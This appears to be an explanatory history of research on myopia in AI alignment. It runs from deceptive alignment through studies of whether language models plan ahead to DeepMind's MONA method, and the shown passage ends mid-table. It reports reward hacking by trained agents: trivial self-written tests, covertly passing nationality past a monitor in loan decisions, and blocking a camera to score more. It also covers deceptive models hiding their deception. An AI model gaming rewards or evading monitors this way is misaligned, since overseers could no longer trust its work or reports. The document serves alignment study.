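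Under the agenda, even a deceptive model that is detected counts as a failure. Training that rewards the overseer's approval may remove the visible deception only by making the model better at hiding it. Early successes at catching deception could also mislead developers, since models that deceive clumsily are easy to catch, while a more capable model might hide its deception from the start.

The method's checks also can't slow training too much, and the best model they allow can't be much worse than the best safe one. This second requirement conflicts with the need for a buffer, because a wider buffer rules out more models that would have been safe and capable.

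*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that an agent with a discount factor of zero might still behave deceptively for superrational reasons, so the condition that every myopic model is safe may not hold. Under another version of myopia suggested in the agenda, the model returns whatever it predicts HCH would return. That version meets the condition only if HCH is safe and the model's predictions of it are accurate enough.

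Udell and Hubinger introduced the agenda as a halted draft from around 2020 and noted that Hubinger's views had since changed. In August 2022, Hubinger posted its central part separately on LessWrong as *Precursor checking for deceptive alignment*.

### How far the work declined

Two rough measures of forum activity are the number of posts that link to *Open Problems with Myopia*, which appeared in March 2021, and the number that readers have filed under LessWrong's *Myopia* tag. The tag held 40 posts in December 2025, including an unrelated one from 2009 on procrastination.

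| Year | Posts linking to *Open Problems with Myopia* | The same, with comments and cross-posts | Posts under the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 10 |
| 2020 | – | – | 6 |
| 2021 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 2022 | 11 | 15 | 8 |
| 2023 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | 1 | 5 | – |

Both counts are zero for 2024, but neither drops immediately after 2021. Links to the post peaked in 2022, partly because several broad surveys of alignment research mentioned it in passing. All three tagged posts from 2025 are about MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind. Most of the 2026 links are in comments, and one is in a post about models that seek reward.

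Attempts to define and verify myopia declined before mentions of it did. The post introducing LCDT received 50 comments and Hubinger's November plan received 46, while the later *How complex are myopic imitators?* received one and *Acceptability Verification* received none. Comments are also a crude measure, since the later two works kept much of their content in outside documents, where readers may have responded.

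Volunteers apply the tag, and they missed Hubinger's November plan. Neither count covers private work at AI companies or academic papers that use other vocabulary. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules*, on how to keep predictors from manipulating outcomes, came out in 2024, when both counts were zero. The evidence therefore shows that public discussion under the name of myopia declined and that efforts to verify myopia fell more sharply, but not that research on the underlying problems stopped.

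### Possible causes

The best-documented cause is that Hubinger changed direction. Much of the remaining work on verification depended on him, because he had written the November plan, supervised Hebbar's study and co-posted the agenda. The statement that the agenda had halted and his views had shifted is direct evidence of this change. It plausibly also reduced other people's interest, since the group was so small, but that is an inference.

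Participants also said they lacked a definition, as Xu and Hubinger had said in March 2021. Within a year there were three candidates: goals that concern only actions, LCDT and Hebbar's decision points. TekhneMakre complained that the November post did not define its terms precisely enough to show which step was hard. When dxu asked in what sense an agent that reasons about the distant future is still myopic, Hubinger answered that it is "non-deceptive", which states the goal of the research but not what an inspector should look for. None of them said that lacking a definition made them stop, and Hubinger still expected a definition to be among the easier parts.

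He was more worried about inspection. He guessed that testing for myopia would be the hardest step, and hoped that work on automating model audits would be a start. No one then had a tool that could extract a decision procedure from a large network, and if Hebbar was right that networks don't resemble compact programs, there might be no simple procedure to extract. It would make sense for researchers to set aside definitions of myopia and work on general tools for understanding networks first, but this too is inference.

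Quintin Pope, another commenter, argued that AI companies adopt whatever gives the best results and would not follow a leader whose safer method worked less well. Hubinger replied that transformers, the design behind modern language models, had become dominant partly because they came first, and that alignment is part of what makes a system useful. Pope agreed about transformers but thought that a company would tolerate only a small loss of capability for a myopic training objective. His objection is a good reason to doubt that companies would have adopted the plan, but it explains the decline in theoretical work less well, since that work had continued despite similar objections from Ngo in 2020.

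Language models probably drew attention away as well. One of the 22 posts under the *Myopia* tag from 2019 to 2021 has GPT or language models in its title, compared with four of the 14 from 2022 and 2023. No participant is on record as having dropped the theory for this reason, and the continued rise of language models can't by itself explain why the tag was empty in 2024. But the earlier debate had lacked a powerful system that anyone could test for signs of looking ahead, and language models, which are trained to predict one token of text at a time, gave researchers one.

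## 2022–2026: Do language models look ahead?

Developers first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position in a document, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The design of these models lets training worsen one prediction slightly to improve another. The training otherwise looks clearly myopic, because each prediction has its own score and the document already exists, so no prediction can change the text that follows.

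### How later tokens shape earlier computation

Nearly all large language models are transformers. At each position, a transformer computes a series of intermediate results, called hidden states, and then makes its prediction. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at later positions use the hidden states from earlier ones. Training to reduce the loss at token 20 therefore also adjusts the network to produce hidden states at token 5 that help with the later prediction.

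If ℓ(j) is the loss at position j, and θ(i) stands for the network's settings as used at position i, then training follows the sum of the gradients

∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i), for every i ≤ j

The terms with i = j change the computation at each position to improve the prediction there, and the terms with i < j change it to improve later predictions.

The pseudonymous researcher janus explained in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) that models start retrieving facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as they process its name, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Suppose this retrieval uses capacity that could have lowered the loss on the next word by 0.1, but lowers the loss on a later word by 0.5. Training favors the retrieval because the total loss falls by 0.4. Demski had argued in 2019 that ordinary learning eliminates such trade-offs, since it adjusts each answer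 using only that answer's own error. That holds for a transformer's outputs but not for its hidden states.

### Three kinds of looking ahead

Early retrieval is only one of the things that "looking ahead" can mean.

| What the model does | Example | Does training on existing text encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computes something now for later use | Retrieves the Eiffel Tower's location on reading its name | Yes |
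| Plans a later word to help choose the present one | Writes "an" because "accountant" will follow | Yes |
| Chooses a worse output now for a better result later | Predicts an unlikely word because easy text follows it | No |

Looking ahead resembles deception only when a model chooses a worse output for a later gain. Early retrieval can also reduce accuracy somewhat, but only because the model's capacity is limited, not because it chooses its output for the sake of what comes next.

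*Steering Behaviour* (2022), by Evan R. Murphy and a co-author, suggests a way to test for such a choice. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data. In 9,999 cases ordinary text comes next, and in one case a strange symbol comes next, followed by a long string of the letter "a". A model that chose outputs to make later text easier to predict would predict the symbol far too often. Training on existing text discourages this, because raising the symbol's probability to one half would add about 0.69 to the loss in each of the 9,999 ordinary cases without making the text after them any easier to predict.

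Caspar Oesterheld, who also worked on self-fulfilling forecasts, illustrated the difference in a comment on janus's essay. In his toy model, a shared component reads the input and passes its results to two others, which make the first and second predictions. If the input is 10, the correct predictions are the 10th and 11th Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89. Suppose the second predictor is too small to compute Fibonacci numbers. The first could make the task easier by outputting 55.0000000000034, which hides the 9th number, 34, in the decimals, so that the second would only have to add 55 and 34. Training doesn't produce this trick, because the second predictor receives the true answer, 55, in place of the first predictor's output, and so its errors are never used to adjust the first predictor. But they are used to adjust the shared component, so training will make the first prediction somewhat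 less accurate if that improves the second enough.

janus used three terms for these distinctions. A model has cognitive myopia if it doesn't think about the future at all, and value myopia if it cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction. It is consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its outputs. janus concluded that training on human text encourages only consequence-blindness, and compared a consequence-blind agent to one that follows LCDT.

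Consequence-blindness depends on the training text being independent of the model, which becomes less true as language models write more of the text online. It also doesn't restrict what the model predicts, so a model that predicts what an ambitious person would do will still output ambitious plans.

### What safe prediction would require

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) based a safety plan on this kind of myopia. It proposed treating a language model as a predictor of what a data-collection process would record, and giving it prompts that make useful human work the most likely continuation. For example, developers could ask for the results of a long research project by AI safety researchers.

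The plan requires a predictor that makes each output the best prediction it can and never picks an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would. The plan allows the predictor to reason about the distant future and to plan its own computation, and excludes only choosing a worse output now for a later gain.

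A language model could predict well throughout training without being a pure predictor. Hubinger and colleagues listed other possibilities for what it might be doing internally, including acting as an agent that maximizes its accuracy over the long run or as a deceptive agent that seeks power. They thought a pure predictor was relatively likely because prediction is a simple goal, and they hoped that tools for inspecting networks would settle the remaining doubt.

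### Measuring preparation for later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured how much models compute for later use. Earlier researchers had found that a model's hidden states contain information about tokens several positions ahead. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for this. In "pre-caching", the model computes things because they will help later, even though they don't help with the present token. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the present token also happens to help later.

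To tell these apart, they trained transformers with the gradients between positions cut. Later positions could still read earlier hidden states, but training treated those states as constants. This puts a stop-gradient, the device that Hubinger had hoped to find inside a myopic model, into the training procedure. It also comes with an exact definition. The network's settings θ* are myopic if

θ* = argmin over θ of Σ ℓ(i)(θ*, …, θ*, θ)

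where the last θ is the settings used at the present position and each θ* before it is the settings used at an earlier one. In other words, if the computation at earlier positions stays as it is, no change at the present position would lower the total loss. The equation has the same form as the one Demski used in 2019 for a player who holds the other players' responses fixed. Wu and colleagues proved that cut-gradient training reaches such settings, but under mathematical conditions that large neural networks don't generally meet.

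They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position, a small transformer receives a random number x. With probability p, it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it must repeat x. Computing sin(10x) for the current number does not help at that position, but computing all ten values at once later is hard for a two-layer network.

With p = 0.3, ordinary training reached a scaled loss of 0.003. Cut-gradient training reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinarily trained model computed values in advance even at p = 0.01, when there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given value.

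On natural language, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on passages of 64 tokens:

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Gradients between positions cut | 3.40 |
| Predicts for itself, but reads the ordinary model's hidden states | 3.26 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |

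Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 under ordinary training and by 1.93 with the gradients cut, so about 94% of the benefit of context did not depend on training the model to prepare for later tokens. The version that read the ordinary model's hidden states could devote all its capacity to the present token, yet its loss was only 0.02 lower. The ordinary model was therefore sacrificing very little accuracy on each token to help predict later ones.

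Cutting gradients reduced performance more in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started these runs from finished models trained with ordinary gradients, so part of the reduction may come from having to undo that earlier training. But janus reported the same trend in informal experiments at the company Conjecture, which trained four ordinary and four cut-gradient transformers. The reduction was minimal at 117 million parameters and grew with model size up to 1.5 billion. janus had no figures to share and warned against treating this as strong evidence.

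Wu and colleagues suggested that cut-gradient models might be easier to interpret, since everything they compute serves to predict the next token. However, these models perform worse than ordinarily trained ones, and the gap appears to grow with scale. They can also still plan a later word whenever doing so improves the present prediction.

### The letter before the insult

Murphy's main experiment tested whether models choose an output because of what would follow it. In one prompt, simplified here, a model must pick one of two answers at random. Answer A combines an insult with several conspiracy theories, and answer B is a friendly offer of help. The researchers recorded only how likely the model was to output each letter. Since the letters are harmless in themselves, a model that avoided A seemed to be anticipating the text that would come after it.

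They averaged the results over 1,088 prompts that varied the wording, the options and their order. Four original GPT-3 models had almost no preference. Three of the four InstructGPT versions, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, clearly favored the letter of the harmless answer. In 1,122 control prompts, where both options were harmless or both were toxic, the preference nearly disappeared. The prompts reused about 32 sets of options in about 25 templates, so the researchers advised readers to imagine wider error bars than the charts show.

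They had designed the experiment to detect non-myopia but later realized that it could not. The prompt already contained the toxic text, beside the letter A, so a model could have learned to avoid any token associated with toxic text without considering what it would write next.

They also had less reason to expect non-myopia than they first thought. They had believed that OpenAI trained these models by reinforcement learning on whole answers, but most had learned by imitating human-written answers and highly rated samples. Raters still judged whole samples, so tokens that tended to lead to bad answers would have become rarer in the training data.

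Murphy and the co-author planned a follow-up comparing prompts where the letter alone is a reasonable answer with prompts that call for repeating the whole option. A model that avoided A more strongly when it would have to repeat the insult would count as non-myopic.

One commenter doubted that even this would work, and described three models that would all avoid A:

- An ordinary predictor receives a prompt introducing a conversation with an AI that never says anything offensive.
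- Another model learns to imitate the first one without needing the prompt.
- A third learns by reinforcement, with a reward at the end of each conversation for saying nothing offensive.

The commenter argued that all three should count as myopic or none should, since all three avoid tokens that usually lead to offensive text. Murphy replied that the training matters, because avoiding A is more likely to come from non-myopic cognition if the model learned from whole answers and nobody has asked it to be inoffensive. But Murphy was inferring how the model decides partly from how developers trained it, and verification was supposed to replace that inference. Murphy agreed that inspecting the model directly would be better, but thought the tools didn't exist yet.

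The same commenter doubted that this type of myopia was among the five most useful things to measure for deceptive alignment. Another reader suggested that an ordinary predictor already estimates what each token will lead to, and that reinforcement learning mostly uses those estimates. If so, there may be no sharp internal change for an inspector to find.

### Planning a word

A third commenter, gwern, argued that even an ordinary predictor must look ahead, because it can't reliably choose between "a" and "an" without some idea of the next word. When gwern described an orange predator from India in a zoo, GPT-3 preferred "a", as in "a tiger". When the animal was an orange ape from Indonesia, GPT-3 was split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", though it went on to write "orangutan" after either one. Murphy accepted that the model was anticipating a later word, but said this was compatible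 with myopia, because anticipating "orangutan" improves the prediction of "an".

By 2025, researchers could look for such plans directly. Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ends in "a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts. At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit".

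They then changed those features to test whether they affected the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted features for an unrelated word such as "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, and often restructured the sentence to fit. The changes worked only when made at the line break. This is good evidence that the model chose the final word in advance and wrote the line to reach it.

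People who write couplets choose words that lead to a rhyme, so a model that predicts their writing well will do the same. Each word on the way to "rabbit" may have been the best available prediction, so the lead-up to the rhyme isn't evidence that the model accepted worse predictions to reach it.

The result also doesn't fully generalize to other models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, counted an internal representation of a later word as a plan only if it caused the model to produce that word and also shaped the words leading up to it. Given "the capital of Texas", a model may represent "Austin" early, but it would write "is" next anyway, so the representation of "Austin" doesn't meet the second condition.

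One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The largest model had features for "accountant", and switching them off made "an" less likely. When the middle-sized models failed, amplifying their features for the planned word by a factor of five made "an" much more likely. gwern's argument was therefore right about capable models, though small ones work without planning.

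Couplets were harder, and the largest Qwen-3 model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models represented the required sound and mostly selected a matching word near the end of the line.

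*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a similar result for most of the open models it covers, including Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion. Their hidden states at the line break contain information that could support a plan, but the models still rely on the last word before the break.

Finding information about later text in a model's hidden states is weaker evidence of planning than it appears. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), hidden states predicted a model's upcoming outputs in a random-generation task. The predictions were much worse for more distant outputs and improved as the model's own earlier outputs accumulated. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the future outputs of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 are just as predictable, although counting requires no plan. To count something as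 planning, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore also requires that changing the representation of a later word changes the words leading up to it.

### From finding plans to ruling them out

The overseer in Hubinger's 2019 proposal would have to confirm that no later consequence of an answer affects the choice of answer. The rhyme studies show that researchers can sometimes find a particular plan in a particular prompt, which nobody could do in 2019, but ruling plans out is much harder. Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead in the other poems or their tools had missed the plans.

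The researchers also knew what to look for, because a rhyming couplet ends in a specific word they could trace back from. A hidden goal may never produce a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from broader actions, such as refusing a request, but note that little work has done this. They also found different mechanisms for different planning tasks, so understanding how a model chooses "an" would not show how it plans anything else.

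Even a complete list of a model's plans would not show whether the model is myopic. The overseer would still have to determine whether the model planned "rabbit" to predict the present word well or accepted a worse word now for a better ending. None of these studies makes that comparison. Behavioral tests don't settle the question either, because a language model given the prisoner's dilemma from Krueger and colleagues' 2020 experiments may answer as a character it is imitating, and the character's patience may differ from the model's. In 2023, janus wrote that it was unclear how anyone could verify that a model's computation was myopic, and the later studies do not provide a method.

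### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Training on existing text gives a model no reason to choose a worse output for a later gain, but reinforcement learning on whole tasks does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, so its early choices determine what it faces later, and a reward at the end gives credit to everything it did along the way.

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug 40% of the time if it writes a patch immediately, and 70% of the time if it first writes a program that reproduces the bug. A model that predicts human text would do whatever programmers usually do. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for a working patch learns to write the program first, even though that step gets no reward by itself.

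Hanna and Ameisen expect training on a model's own outputs to encourage planning as well. In ordinary pretraining, a model that fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a" incurs a small loss on that token, but the document then supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. A model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this prediction, though *ParaScopes* (2025) cites earlier evidence that training on human feedback changes how models represent upcoming text.

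The safety plan in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is vulnerable to this change. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model is still a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback. If it isn't, they wrote, none of their methods for keeping the model safe would apply.

A model can give something up within a task and still be myopic over an episode, whereas deceptive alignment depends on gains after the episode ends. In a note on *Steering Behaviour*, Aidan O'Gara suggested that two of a language model's outputs belong to the same episode if the model used one to produce the other. O'Gara thought it would be much more surprising to find a model improving its rewards on text it did not generate, for instance by biasing the person who rates it.

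An anonymous essay from November 2023, written under Levine's supervision, listed six ways that a model could nevertheless develop goals that extend to later episodes. Several were familiar, including selection among many models and deals with past selves. Its running example is an AI that earns a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. Such an AI might learn the goal of collecting stamps forever, because that goal is simpler than one with a deadline of 11:59 pm.

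The essay also repeats, without experimental evidence, Hubinger's argument that short-sightedness could be unstable. Suppose the AI wants only blue stamps, so it passes up many others and scores badly. If a training update made it care about later days, it might start collecting every color to avoid further changes to its goal, and its score would rise. Training could therefore favor far-sightedness, especially if correcting the goal required a larger change to the network.

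Longer tasks also weaken the protection that myopia over an episode offers. If one reward covers a week of work, an agent that cares only about that week can still hide a mistake on Monday or disable a check on Tuesday to improve its score on Friday.

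## 2025–2026: Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *MONA* (2025), which proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a way to train agents for long tasks without rewarding them for acting now to raise their scores later. Training reinforces each action with a score given at the time, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later events don't change that score.

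The idea goes back to Christiano's approval-directed agents. Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, defended short-sighted training against Ngo in 2020. *MONA* turned the idea into an exact objective and tested it on language models.

It targets reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating does this in a single step. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps, none of which would earn the high reward alone. For example, an agent might write easy tests for a program and then write a bad program that passes them.

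Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behavior and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that developers would always notice. They gave the example of a move AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In Go, the reward is exactly right, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores well could be brilliant or could be exploiting a flaw, and people may be unable to tell which.

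### The three objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the discounted sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the task, and purely myopic training maximizes only r(i), the reward at the present step. With MONA, the agent maximizes

r(i) + A(i)

where A(i) is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects.

The berry-gathering robot from the 2020 dispute shows the difference. On the first day it can pick berries, build a ladder, or paint stones red to fool the camera that will count berries on the second day.

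| Action on day 1 | Ordinary training | Purely myopic training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick berries | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Build a ladder | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Paint stones | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Only MONA favors the ladder. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the painting as a trick, only to see no benefit in it.

This works only if the overseer bases approval on a forecast. If the overseer waited until the second day, checked the camera and then scored the first day's action, painting stones would earn 100 again.

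To use MONA with a standard algorithm, developers let the agent complete a task, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step as if it were a complete episode. In process supervision, a common technique, an overseer also scores individual steps, but later rewards are usually still passed back to earlier actions, so the agent learns to take steps that look good and also set up a high score at the end.

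An agent trained this way can outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would collect by continuing from the resulting situation. The agent can always choose the action the expert would, so if it picks the highest-scoring action, it does at least as well as the expert. If the approval instead reflects the best possible continuation, the agent finds the best possible policy.

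However, both results measure success by the same flawed reward. An overseer who forecast the camera's readings perfectly would approve of painting stones, so Ngo's 2020 argument still applies. MONA is therefore safer than ordinary training only when the overseer's forecast leaves out the ways to exploit the reward.

### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues stated the benefit as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could get more utility by controlling that variable directly. In a diagram with one decision, this means the variable lies on a path from the decision to a utility node.

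In a two-step task, the first action affects the first state, which affects both the first reward and the second state. The second state then affects the second reward. In ordinary training, both rewards are utility nodes, so the agent has an incentive to control everything on the path from the first action through both states to the second reward.

With MONA, the only utility nodes for the first action are the immediate reward and the approval for that action, both of which depend on the first state. The first action still affects the second state and second reward, but no arrow in the diagram leads from them to the first action's utility. Theorem 3.1 extends this to any number of steps. When a MONA agent takes the action at step i, it has a control incentive on the state, reward and approval at step i, and on no later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has one on every state and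 reward from step i onward.

The overseer can look at the immediate result of an action, since the diagram already has an arrow from the first state to the approval. If an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on the menu by mistake, the overseer can see the menu page and approve of going back. But an arrow from the second state to the first action's approval would create a new path through the second state, so the theorem would no longer hold.

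MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to control the approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising to a human rater. The theorem rules out only preparing now to deceive the rater later.

### Tests that are too easy

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short Python problems. In the first step, the agent read a problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and its expected output. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem well. In the second step, the agent wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The agent also lost 0.002 points for each character of code.

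The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They trained on 649 problems, evaluated on 500, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training let the reward for the program influence how the agent wrote tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried sentences and a string of spaces.

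By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting its own tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Leaving out the sorting command also reduced the ordinary agent's length penalty by about 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary agent switched to programs that always returned the same value.

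The ordinary agent earned more reward in training than the MONA agent but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. MONA did not reward the agent for writing varied tests: trivial ones were also correct, so they scored just as well in the first step. But unlike ordinary training, MONA didn't reward trivial tests for making the program easier to write.

### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model processed invented loan applications. It summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

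The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

Over five seeds, the ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality in a form that the monitor did not detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the agent's accuracy fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

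The monitor mattered less than the researchers expected. In one run, they accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still conveyed it covertly. The researchers suspected that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that penalties teach models to hide things, but this limitation doesn't affect the comparison with MONA.

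They also checked whether the strategy really took two steps by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the untrained copy did nearly as well with them as the agent did, so the agent was mostly exploiting how any copy would respond. Later, the agent increasingly outperformed the untrained copy, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

A further experiment, with two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no stable reward hacking for MONA to prevent. The researchers had expected it to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this and earned more when they did, but then went back to competing. They also competed under MONA.

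### Blocking the camera

The researchers used the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, to study longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes into a hole, gaining 1 point per box and losing 0.01 per move. The designers want it to deliver only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. For instance, if delivering one box takes 8 moves and the trick takes 20, the agent gets 0.92 points for the intended plan and 1.80 for the trick.

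The researchers based the approval on how well an ideal agent, which delivers one box and stops, would do from each situation. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. The agent delivered one box when this horizon was one step, which is MONA, and blocked the camera when the horizon was long enough.

The result also held for a small neural network trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Another test started with a network that always blocked the camera. MONA trained this behavior away in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behavior from scratch, so MONA doesn't depend on the agent failing to discover the trick.

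Real overseers are not this accurate, so the researchers added random errors to the approval. Larger errors made the one-step agent less reliable, and agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval.

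Choosing a horizon between one step and the whole task is harder in practice. The researchers built versions where blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes, and found that the more boxes the trick needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. Developers won't know how complicated undiscovered tricks are, so they have to guess cautiously.

### Forecasts and results

Some natural ways of improving the approval undo its benefit. In the loan task, the researchers had an untrained copy of the model finish each application and used the score of the copy's decision as the approval for the agent's summary. Although the copy was never trained and so couldn't learn to coordinate with the agent, the agent learned to convey nationality to it, and nationality again affected the decisions.

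Farquhar and colleagues listed six ways to produce approval, in rough order from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | The agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge it |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
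| Finishes the task personally in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | The method is the same as ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method, which the researchers expected to be the right choice in many cases. They left it to others to measure how safety and performance change from one method on the list to the next.

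The prediction market shows how easily a seemingly better overseer can cause trouble. Traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a loan summary would correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

### What it costs

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. Developers therefore have to choose steps that are small enough to evaluate and too small to cause unacceptable harm. A weak agent's steps might be long, but Farquhar and colleagues thought the limit on step size might be severe for an agent far more capable than people, and they didn't know how severe.

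MONA also discards good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. A MONA agent would probably never have learned AlphaGo's surprising move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. Ngo had pointed out the same drawback in 2020. *MONA* accepts it in exchange for safety in settings where people can't trust the final score.

The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too limited in their uses to justify the loss. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first, but warned that training an agent against an imperfect monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, just as a weak antibiotic can breed a resistant infection.

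Training on human ratings of single chatbot replies is already close to MONA, because each rating adjusts only the reply it concerns. MONA's disadvantage arises mainly when developers want an agent to learn from how a long task turned out. If long-horizon training causes obvious problems, developers will probably shorten the horizon without safety researchers having to persuade them, but if they can't see the problems, MONA will seem to them to just lower scores.

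The best commercial case for MONA lies between these. Suppose a coding agent learns to leave out error checks because this makes its programs faster, and the programs crash months later. Nobody traces the crashes to the training method. A company that had also trained an agent with MONA might notice that that agent's programs crashed less often, which would give the company a reason to switch. For this to happen, MONA would already have to work well, so someone would have to work out how to provide good approval before the benefit was obvious.

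### An incentive removed from training

Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step reward hacking: "It just removes the incentive from RL [reinforcement learning] to do so." They gave two reasons, one about training and one about the trained model.

First, an agent can find a long-term trick by luck. If the first step of the trick happens to earn high approval, training will reinforce it, and the agent may then discover the rest. A longer horizon also doesn't always lead to a higher score. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a worse path and ends with −91. The researchers therefore couldn't prove that a given horizon excludes a given class of tricks. They considered accidental discovery much less dangerous than a deliberate search, since tricks that look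 good over a long period are hard to find.

The second reason is that a model may have goals that its training doesn't reward. Farquhar and colleagues, citing Ngo's 2020 essay, noted that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks for reasons of its own.

Elsewhere they described the MONA agent as one that may know how to carry out an undetectable trick but does not "care" about later rewards. The theorem describes an agent whose utility is the reward for its current step. It doesn't establish that a trained model is indifferent to later rewards, because the model's utility may be something else, as Mikulik had pointed out in 2019.

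MONA therefore doesn't rule out the deceptive robot on the three-by-three grid, since an overseer would approve of everything it does in training. MONA is an unusually careful form of myopic training, but none of its experiments test whether it produces myopic cognition. It may still help people detect deception indirectly, if it keeps models from learning to hide their reasoning as the loan agent did.

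### Overseers that have to learn

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from an exact calculation of the ideal agent's prospects. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that calculation with an overseer that had to learn from examples. Heath, an independent researcher, first confirmed the original contrast from data that Google DeepMind had released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned overseer |
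|---|---|---|---|
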